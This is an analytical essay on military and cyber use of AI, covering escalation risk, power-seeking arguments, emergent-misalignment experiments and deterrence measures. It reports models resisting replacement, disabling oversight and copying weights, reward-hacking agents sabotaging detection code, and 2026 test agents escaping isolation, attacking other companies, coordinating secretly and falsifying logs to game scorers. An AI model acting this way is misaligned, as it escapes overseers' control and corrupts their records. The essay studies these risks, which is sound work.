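The record comes mostly from ordinary rivalry. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that policymakers have no direct experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis, and an operation that one side intends as a way out could make the crisis worse. Healey and Jervis similarly think cyber operations may relieve pressure in calm periods but become more dangerous in acute crises. Years of spying without a war are therefore only weak evidence against their warning about early use in a crisis.

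### Whether the record covers AI agents

NotPetya, malicious code that Russian military intelligence released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, spread without supervision to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. The United States and its allies responded by publicly blaming Russia, imposing sanctions and bringing criminal charges. Governments can evidently tolerate a very destructive accident when the alternative is fighting a nuclear power.

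But NotPetya's programmers had fixed in advance what it would do. An AI agent chooses its next step based on what it finds, so its operators may not know beforehand which systems it will enter. In tests, agents have already gone beyond their limits. Some of the reasons for restraint also depend on people. An officer who knows that damaging a hospital might bring retaliation can stop an operation, while an agent told only to steal certain documents may lack that knowledge or give it too little weight. Its operators could write limits on such damage into its instructions, but rivals have often left those limits unspoken.

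Agents could also greatly increase the number of operations. Suppose each operation between rivals has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to war. About 74 percent of the time, 300 operations would then lead to no war, and observers might conclude that the risk was negligible. Over 10,000 operations, at least one war would be almost certain. The true chance per operation may be much smaller, particularly if most of the additional operations are minor. The example shows only that a few hundred operations without a war cannot rule out a risk that matters at a larger scale.

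Responsibility may become harder to establish as well. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Even if an agent leaves traces as obvious as those Google found, the victim may not know who sent it or what its orders were. If an agent shut down a port by mistake during a crisis, the government that launched it could truthfully deny having ordered the attack. Its rival would have little reason to believe the denial, and might have only days before it lost its own access to the other side's networks.

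## Judging whether military and cyber use makes AI systems seek power

An agent that shuts down a port by mistake has misjudged its task. It would be more dangerous if an agent took over machines, or stopped its operators from switching it off, because doing so helped it complete its task. Rivalry between states can give an AI system the means to do this, but the system would still need a reason.

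### Why power helps with many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines. Being switched off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is known as instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate steps.

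Suppose an agent's task takes ten days and there is a 3 percent chance each day that its operators will stop it, which gives it a 74 percent chance of finishing. If it could safely disable the off switch, it would be certain to finish, whether the task was to plan a battle or tidy a database. For a task that takes an hour, disabling the switch would raise the chance of finishing by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The incentive is much stronger for long tasks, but it also depends on the risk of getting caught. If tampering with the switch carried a 40 percent chance of immediate shutdown, the agent with the ten-day task would be more likely to finish if it left the switch alone.

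This shows that power is useful, but not that any particular system will seek it. The calculation assumes that the agent's only goal is to finish the task. If its goal were to finish within the limits its operators had set, disabling the switch would be a failure. Developers try to train systems to have this second goal, and much of the dispute is about how often training produces the first instead.

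Some models have resisted replacement in experiments. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites two studies in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. The models sometimes made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable the software overseeing them, or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The researchers set up these conflicts on purpose, so the studies are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

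### Which of Carlsmith's conditions military use strengthens

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the worry as a series of linked claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems can also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on a sudden jump in capabilities or on one actor dominating the world.

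His probabilities are below, each conditional on the steps above it, with a judgment of how military and cyber use would affect each step.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Likely effect of military and cyber use |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Somewhat likelier, through extra funding |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Likelier if states fear a rival |
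| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | Unclear |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Likelier, through access to weapons and networks |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Likelier if the systems are hard to interrupt |
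| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If military use raised the fourth probability to 80 percent and the fifth to 50 percent, the product would be about 8 percent. Those two increases are hypothetical, and whether they are justified depends on what armed forces ask their systems to do.

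Armed forces want AI agents that can plan far ahead. Military campaigns and cyber intrusions can last for weeks, so they also have reason to buy agents that keep working despite setbacks. But a system can make long plans without having long-lasting goals. For example, an agent that schedules six months of supply flights may have no goal beyond delivering the schedule.

Unlike most office software, military systems also face opponents and must expect them to try to deceive, block or destroy them. Training for this rewards systems for anticipating what others will do and hiding their own intentions. Salib and Goldstein count such abilities as part of strategic reasoning, which they consider necessary for a real conflict between people and AI. They point to CICERO, an AI system that played the board game Diplomacy better than the average person, partly by forming alliances and then breaking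 them. These skills would also work against a system's operators, but having them doesn't give the system a reason to use them that way. CICERO may have broken alliances only because it was playing a role in a game, as may a model that escalates in a wargame.

Access to weapons and networks increases the damage a system could do, but not its motive for doing it. Most autonomous weapons are also too narrow to fit Carlsmith's description. A drone that can recognise tanks, for example, cannot plan against the people who launched it. A cyber agent is closer to the description, because it can plan in general terms and works on networks through which it might copy itself.

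Armed forces deliberately make their systems hard to interrupt. An enemy will jam radio links and forge orders to stop, so a drone may have to continue without contact, and software must reject commands it cannot authenticate. The American limits on suppliers' power to switch off military AI have a similar purpose. This resistance isn't power-seeking, because the designers intend it, but it would make a system harder to stop if the system started acting against them.

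Training could also unintentionally teach a system to ignore its commanders. If 49 of every 50 stop orders in a training exercise were forged, a system that ignored all of them would be right 98 percent of the time, and a poorly designed training process would reward it for doing so. Testers could catch this by checking the system's response to genuine orders separately, and armed forces have good reason to do so because they depend on obedience.

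Military and cyber use therefore strengthens several of the conditions that would make power-seeking dangerous. It is less clear whether such use makes AI systems' goals worse. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds another condition, that some systems can distinguish training from deployment. Such a system could behave well in a military test and differently in the field.

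### When narrow training changes general behaviour

Training on a narrow task might worsen a system's goals even if nobody intends it to. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned (for example, it said that AI should enslave humans), compared with none of the original GPT-4o's answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent.

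The general misbehaviour depended more on the apparent purpose of the code than on the code itself. It disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. They also tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests. It was more willing than the insecure-code model to help with such requests, but much less likely to give misaligned answers to the open-ended questions.

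Anthropic found a similar effect in training closer to what companies do. Its 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that allowed such cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a project to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. A cheating detector it wrote was only 65 percent as effective as a comparison model's.

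Standard safety training made this model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating or using more varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped. It still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent, probably because the model no longer associated cheating with being a bad actor in general.

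Later work suggests that developers might be able to predict some of the damage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. Adjusting the learning schedule was less promising, as they didn't find strong runs in which general alignment improved and the model learned the narrow task equally well.

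None of these experiments used military data, and no public study appears to have trained a model on targeting records or war plans and then tested its general behaviour. The existing results suggest some reason to worry, because learning to enter networks secretly and mislead their defenders resembles writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user. But the security-class result suggests that the harm might not spread if the training data gave a legitimate purpose for each operation. Removing a model's refusals so that it meets "any lawful use" terms may also be less harmful than teaching it to deceive the people it works for.

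An armed force could test whether military use makes a model seek power by training three copies of it. Two would learn from the same operational records, but only one of them would also get an explanation of who authorised each action and why. The third would learn from civilian logistics records. Testers would then ask all three open-ended questions and give them long tasks with tools, because Anthropic's model looked safe in conversation but wasn't safe as an agent. The force could publish the scores and keep the data secret.

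### A game in which each side gains by attacking first

A system might also act against people because it expects them to act against it. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between humanity and AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have different goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
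|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. In the model, an attack by people includes ordinary acts such as switching an AI system off or retraining it. A company that can replace a system sharing 40 percent of its goals with one sharing 80 percent has a strong commercial reason to do so. Threats of punishment would not deter the old system from attacking, because it already expects to lose everything.

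The incentive to act first is mostly preventive. People would act because AI will be stronger later, and an AI system would act because people will eventually replace it. If the system learned that people were about to shut it down, its attack would instead be preemptive.

Salib and Goldstein say that the relationship between the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers, and acknowledge that other games might fit. Their assumption that an AI system would gain so much by attacking is questionable. Suppose an attack on people who had left the system alone would bring it 5,000 if it worked and nothing if it failed. Attacking would beat peace only if the chance of success exceeded 60 percent. A system with a 20 percent chance would therefore leave people alone if it trusted them to do the same. If it expected them to delete it, however, it would do better to attack, even with a poor chance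 of success.

Salib and Goldstein do not apply the game to today's systems, which they consider too weak for a real contest because people can reliably control them. A stronger objection is that a future system might not care about what happens after it is switched off. If its goal is to get a good score on today's task, it loses little when its developer replaces it next month. The game applies only to systems with goals that extend beyond the task, and training may or may not produce such goals.

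Another objection is that "the AI" may not be a single player. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, and an armed force may use models from several companies. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies with identical goals would act as a single player if they could coordinate.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change the game by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI could then profit from repeated trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed, but that is true only if the future loses value very slowly. If each exchange is worth even 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000. That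 rate of discount is about 20 percent a year with one exchange a day, but only 0.7 percent a year with one a month.

Profitable trade would not remove the fear of attack either, because a side that trades while the other attacks still gets nothing. If lasting trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a side would do better by trading only if it were more than 50 percent sure the other would trade too. Such trust would be hard to build with a secret military system whose owner might retire it at any time.

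*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a later post on the same problem, calls the model a notable exception in a field with almost no formal analysis of conflict between people and AGI. The model usefully explains how mutual fear could lead to an attack, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers ran these tests, and none was a military deployment.

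The largest case came from OpenAI, which in July tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The company's short account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

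OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

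OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but few of them found the shared message board. If the total was at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used it. Among 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, however, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack.

People regained control, but slowly. OpenAI says in its technical report that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity in an earlier run, and on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. After further trouble, the company took the affected service offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. By 23 July, it had shut down nearly all work with the research model and related models.

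Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The UK AI Security Institute used a full simulation to measure how often models would attack targets outside their task. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from greater willingness to attack and how much from greater skill.

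### Misconfiguration, gaming the test or power-seeking?

Badly built tests are one possible explanation for the incidents. OpenAI's test included many tasks that were probably impossible. The company says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, yet those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If the tasks had been solvable and the agents better isolated, most of the agents would probably never have found one another.

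But a faulty test better explains how the agents got out than why they tried. OpenAI found that agents had already started leaving messages for one another during training in May. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the surrounding systems without authorisation more often over time. Training sometimes rewarded them for completing tasks this way. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned, so it does not attribute them entirely to a configuration error.

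There is strong evidence that the hundreds of agents that attacked another company were gaming the test. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they seemed mainly interested in learning how the automated scorer worked, and less interested in stealing the answers. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, but had found a way to produce the required answers. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers honestly, and they wanted to learn how to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

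The agents were trying to pass, whether they were looking for answers or for information about the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not hiding from people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

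An agent can, however, game a test and seek power at the same time. The agents gained access, passwords and helpers that their operators never meant them to have. That is power-seeking, even if their only goal was a better score. It is also close to Omohundro's prediction that a machine with a harmless goal would break into other computers because doing so helped it reach that goal.

The incident provides much less evidence of a lasting desire for power. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help others. An agent concerned only with its own survival or score would not do that. The behaviour is more consistent with copies that share a goal, which supports Salib and Goldstein's view that many copies could act as one player. But METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together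 in other settings, so they may have cooperated out of misplaced habit more than a common plan.

These conclusions depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why they acted as they did. METR also had too many records to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. METR noticed no lies in that analysis but could not rule them out. It also did not examine whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

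Still, the best explanation is that the agents were trying to game the test, and misconfiguration gave them much of the opportunity. They sought power as a way to pass. This is less alarming than a plan to take over, because they had little reason to continue once they could pass. But it also means that an AI system can start seeking power without hating its operators or caring about its own survival.

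It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to military use. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If 5 percent of test runs led to a break-in, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 2,000. OpenAI also says its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

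An agency that wanted a model for hacking would have to switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, as OpenAI did for its test, and it would want an agent that kept working when its first attempts failed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. In these respects a military cyber operation would be more like the test than like ChatGPT.

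But an agency could isolate its AI agents more carefully and have people approve each new target. The US Army's cyber command still has a person check all its agents' work. No government has published figures on how often its agents exceed their orders, so outsiders can't tell whether such precautions are enough.

Impossible tasks would be harder to avoid in military cyber operations. OpenAI could in principle have removed the broken tasks from its test, but an officer who orders an agent into an enemy network often can't know whether there is a way in. A persistent agent that didn't find one might try to get in through a neutral company's servers. If its operators noticed as late as OpenAI did, the company's government might find out before them.

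## Choosing measures that weaken the incentive to act first

A state has less reason to act first if it would gain little by doing so, if it doesn't expect its rival to attack or overpower it, or if it could survive a first strike without disaster. Measures that improve one of these conditions can worsen another. For example, hiding data centres makes them harder to attack but also harder to inspect.

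### Reducing the gain from a strike or a lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims only to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever course the technology takes, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

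Suppose a rival values each month of delay to an American project at 2 units and expects to lose 15 units from retaliation and reduced trade if it attacks. If a strike would delay the project by a year, the rival gains 24 units and attacks. If spare computers and backup power cut the delay to six months, it gains only 12 units and does better to hold off.

Resilience can also weaken the motive to race. In the example for RAND's race model, the gain from accelerating was 16 and the shared cost was 10. If stronger defences raised the value of coming second from 20 to 60, the gain would fall to 8. This is less than the shared cost, so a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. But each country's choice depends on how well it could itself cope with coming second, so American defences would not make China more willing to hold back.

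The main drawback of resilience is that it protects reckless projects as well as careful ones. It therefore undermines MAIM, the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. If no outsider can stop a project, only its owner's caution and its country's laws restrain it. Weapons meant to counter a rival's AI may also look like preparations for an attack.

An operator could test its resilience by cutting off its largest site without warning and timing the recovery. It is harder to tell whether a rival has noticed that resilience. If the rival's hackers kept trying to get into the power and cooling systems of data centres, that would probably mean the rival still saw a benefit in attacking them.

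Mazarr's separate proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country overwhelming power. If one system pulled far ahead in hacking, weapons design and strategy within a few weeks, he would be wrong, and resilience measures such as backup generators would do little to protect rival countries.

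Governments therefore need to know how large a lead is. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Developing this ability would be cheap compared with moving data centres, and it could prevent a panic over a lead likely to last only three months. But the assessment could also confirm leaders' worst fears by finding that the lead would last.

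Some of the same preparations would help if an AI system escaped control without any attack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written in advance. RAND also suggests that if damaging AI incidents become common, the ability to withstand them may give a country an advantage. A government could therefore justify spending on these preparations even if it never expected a rival to attack.

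### Making restraint believable

A state may also attack early because it fears what a stronger rival would do later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy. Their proposal does not require the United States to slow down or give up its lead.

A country's ordinary promises of restraint are weak if AI could let it overpower everyone, because it would then have less need of a good reputation. Its government may also change, or its leaders may want different things once such power is within reach. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would spend just as much. It has at least as much reason as a restrained one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready.

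A penalty works better if it falls only on a government that breaks its word. One mechanism Patell and Guest explore is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States would place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States tried to overpower a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the chips would stay there indefinitely, the United States couldn't wait to get them back before attacking.

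An aggressive American government would gain *V* by overpowering China and suffer harm *m* by losing the chips. The deposit restrains even that government if *m* is at least *V*. If *V* is 60 and *m* is 70, for example, the government would keep its promise. But powerful AI could make the chips cheap to replace. If that lowered *m* to 30, the deposit would no longer restrain the government.

China also has to decide whether to wait. If it would lose 20 from a war now and 100 from being overpowered later, it should wait as long as it puts the chance of being overpowered at 20 percent or less. Patell and Guest use this condition to show how a possible change of government could undermine a promise. However, such a change matters only if the deposit is too small to restrain the new government. If *m* exceeds *V* for every government that might come to power, China does not need to worry about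 an election.

Even a deposit that is too small might prevent a war, because China would be uncertain about much else. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk is 25 percent, so China attacks. If the deposit lowers the chance of hostile use to 35 percent, the combined risk is 17.5 percent and China waits. Patell and Guest similarly argue that restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure about American abilities and intentions.

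The United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and China at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on China. If the deposited chips ran the most advanced models, thieves would have another place to steal those models from. If they ran only minor models, losing the chips would hurt the United States less.

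One sign that the commitment was failing would be a rapid buildup of chips at home. If a fifth of America's chips were abroad and its domestic stock then quadrupled, the share abroad would fall to about 6 percent. Patell and Guest recommend regular talks partly because it may not be clear until it is too late whether a rival believes the commitment.

They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and are unsure that it should. Less drastic steps include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and giving more members of Congress full reports on secret weapons derived from AI. Even these steps could backfire, because a rival might take new rules for such weapons as evidence that the weapons are coming.

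### Checking how countries use their computers

Verification gives countries evidence, rather than just promises, that their rivals are complying with an agreement. In the race models, it can sustain restraint between countries that would otherwise rush. Each country would need to know that its rival's declared powerful systems comply with the agreement and that the rival has no undeclared ones. Patell and Guest consider both difficult to verify with current technology.

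For known systems, inspectors could require a data centre to log its computations, then rerun a random sample. If 2 percent of the logged computations were false, a sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one false one. But rerunning them requires access to valuable code and data, so both sides would need a secure place to do it. Inspectors would also have to keep checking that the model in use is the one they tested, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

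Finding hidden systems depends on counting chips. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 2 percent, the country could have 20,000 in a secret data centre. A training run that took 100,000 chips 100 days would take that centre at least 500 days, so inspectors would have more than a year to find the centre. If better algorithms reduced the necessary computing by three quarters, inspectors could have only 125 days. Inspectors therefore have to count more accurately as algorithms improve.

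Missing chips, unexplained electricity use and repeated delays in admitting inspectors would be warning signs, but none would prove cheating, since companies lose equipment and have secrets to protect. An agreement would need to specify in advance what access a country must give to clear up a suspicion. Otherwise either side might treat an accounting error as a reason to resume racing.

An attacker could use a list of data centres prepared for inspectors to choose targets. Verification therefore conflicts with Mazarr's advice to hide parts of the AI infrastructure, though not with his advice to harden it and build in spare capacity. A country that could survive an attack could reveal more to inspectors with less risk.

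Counting chips also does little to limit autonomous weapons, because a drone's targeting software can run on a small onboard computer. Inspecting computing use is much better suited to agreements about training the most powerful models.

### Keeping people in decisions to escalate

Limits on automated escalation reduce the harm from a mistaken first move. Suppose a mistaken first shot has an 80 percent chance of provoking an automated reply, and each reply has the same chance of provoking another from the other side. The shot would then lead to at least four replies 41 percent of the time. If one side's officers had to approve its first reply and stopped three quarters of mistaken exchanges at that point, the figure would fall to about 10 percent, even if the other side changed nothing.

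Armed forces could still let software shoot down incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a person. But they could require human approval before it fired at the ship that launched them, entered another country's networks or attacked a new kind of target. They could also make it stop after a set number of shots until a person decides whether to continue.

These limits fail if officers approve everything or if commanders suspend them in a crisis. Officials could watch for approval times that shrink to a few seconds, officers missing errors planted to test them, and a growing list of exceptions. An attack might also succeed while an officer is still checking whether it is real.

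Engineers could build some limits into the weapons themselves. Patell and Guest note that a weapon restricted to a certain area needs to detect only its own location. A weapon that can fire only after an attack would have to detect one, and both its owner and its enemy would have reasons to feed it false information. A rival would also need evidence that the weapon's owner had no large stock of weapons without the restriction.

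### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It also doesn't cover software that warns leaders of an attack or drafts their options. Still, it doesn't require either country to give up anything it is likely to want, and it gives officials in both countries a reason to oppose automated launch.

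The two governments went further in September 2026, after President Trump met Xi. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

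If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network by mistake, American officials could use the channel to identify the agent and explain how to stop it. China might not believe them, so they would also need to share records of the agent's instructions. The channel would work only if the other side answered. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Regular test calls would show whether the equipment and staff were ready, but not whether leaders would talk when they were angry.

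Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a UN convention on conventional arms. A group of experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement that would prohibit some weapons and restrict others. Its mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block an outcome. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. No treaty in force specifically limits autonomous weapons.

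A treaty without the main military powers could still influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it would do little to ease those powers' fear of one another. A treaty that included them would be hard to verify, so governments might start by exchanging test procedures and accident reports.

### What the US defence bill would change

The US defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 could put limits on autonomous weapons and military AI into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise these systems, intervene and shut them down. The systems would also need fail-safes for manual control and have to keep records of how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

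The draft would also write into law the weapons review that Directive 3000.09 now requires as policy. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the review, because it can waive policies but not statutes. The draft would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still let it help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use too. The draft would also create a repository to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

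The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and calls for the infrastructure to use AI agents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The office that would have to confirm that systems work against a capable enemy faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. Strict testing rules will achieve little if there are too few testers to apply them.

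The House bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version approved in committee also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster deployment and better reporting can coexist only if somebody has the authority to halt a deployment when the reports show problems.

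None of these provisions is law yet. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill on 14 July 2026, when Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The House narrowly passed its own version on 22 July. By mid-November the Senate had still not taken up the bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The negotiations were still under way on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, so the AI rules may have to wait for a spending deal.

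If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will start again. The Senate's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the limits would have a good chance of returning in the new Congress.

### Does restraint invite exploitation?

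Critics argue that if only one side holds back, its rival benefits. This is a strong objection to slowing down without verification, because in RAND's race model, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too.

The objection is weaker against promises about how a country will use its AI. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would restrain itself for its own benefit, and would only need to value avoiding a preventive war more than being able to threaten its rivals' survival. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes put stability ahead of the ability to win a nuclear war when it designed its nuclear forces. But they acknowledge that a rival could use its fears as leverage to demand unreasonable commitments.

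How much a state can achieve alone depends on the measure:

| Measure | Benefit if only one state adopts it | What a rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity and stronger defences | Less damage from attacks and accidents | Little, though it may build more weapons in response |
| Human approval before striking back | Fewer mistaken exchanges | The delay, if it can destroy forces before they reply |
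| Human control of nuclear launch | Fewer ways for software to start a nuclear war | Little, if enough weapons would survive a first strike |
| Chips in escrow abroad | Possibly a lower risk of preventive attack | The host country, which it could pressure or attack |
| Opening data centres to inspectors | Less suspicion of secret projects | Stolen secrets and better information for an attack |
| Slower AI development | More time to test its own systems | The chance to catch up or take the lead |

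A state could adopt the first three measures on its own, provided it kept automatic defences against fast attacks. It could offer to allow inspections and slow its development if its rival did the same, starting with a few sites or a short pause. If the rival cheated, the state would lose some time and some secrets, but it would still have its defences and its control over escalation.
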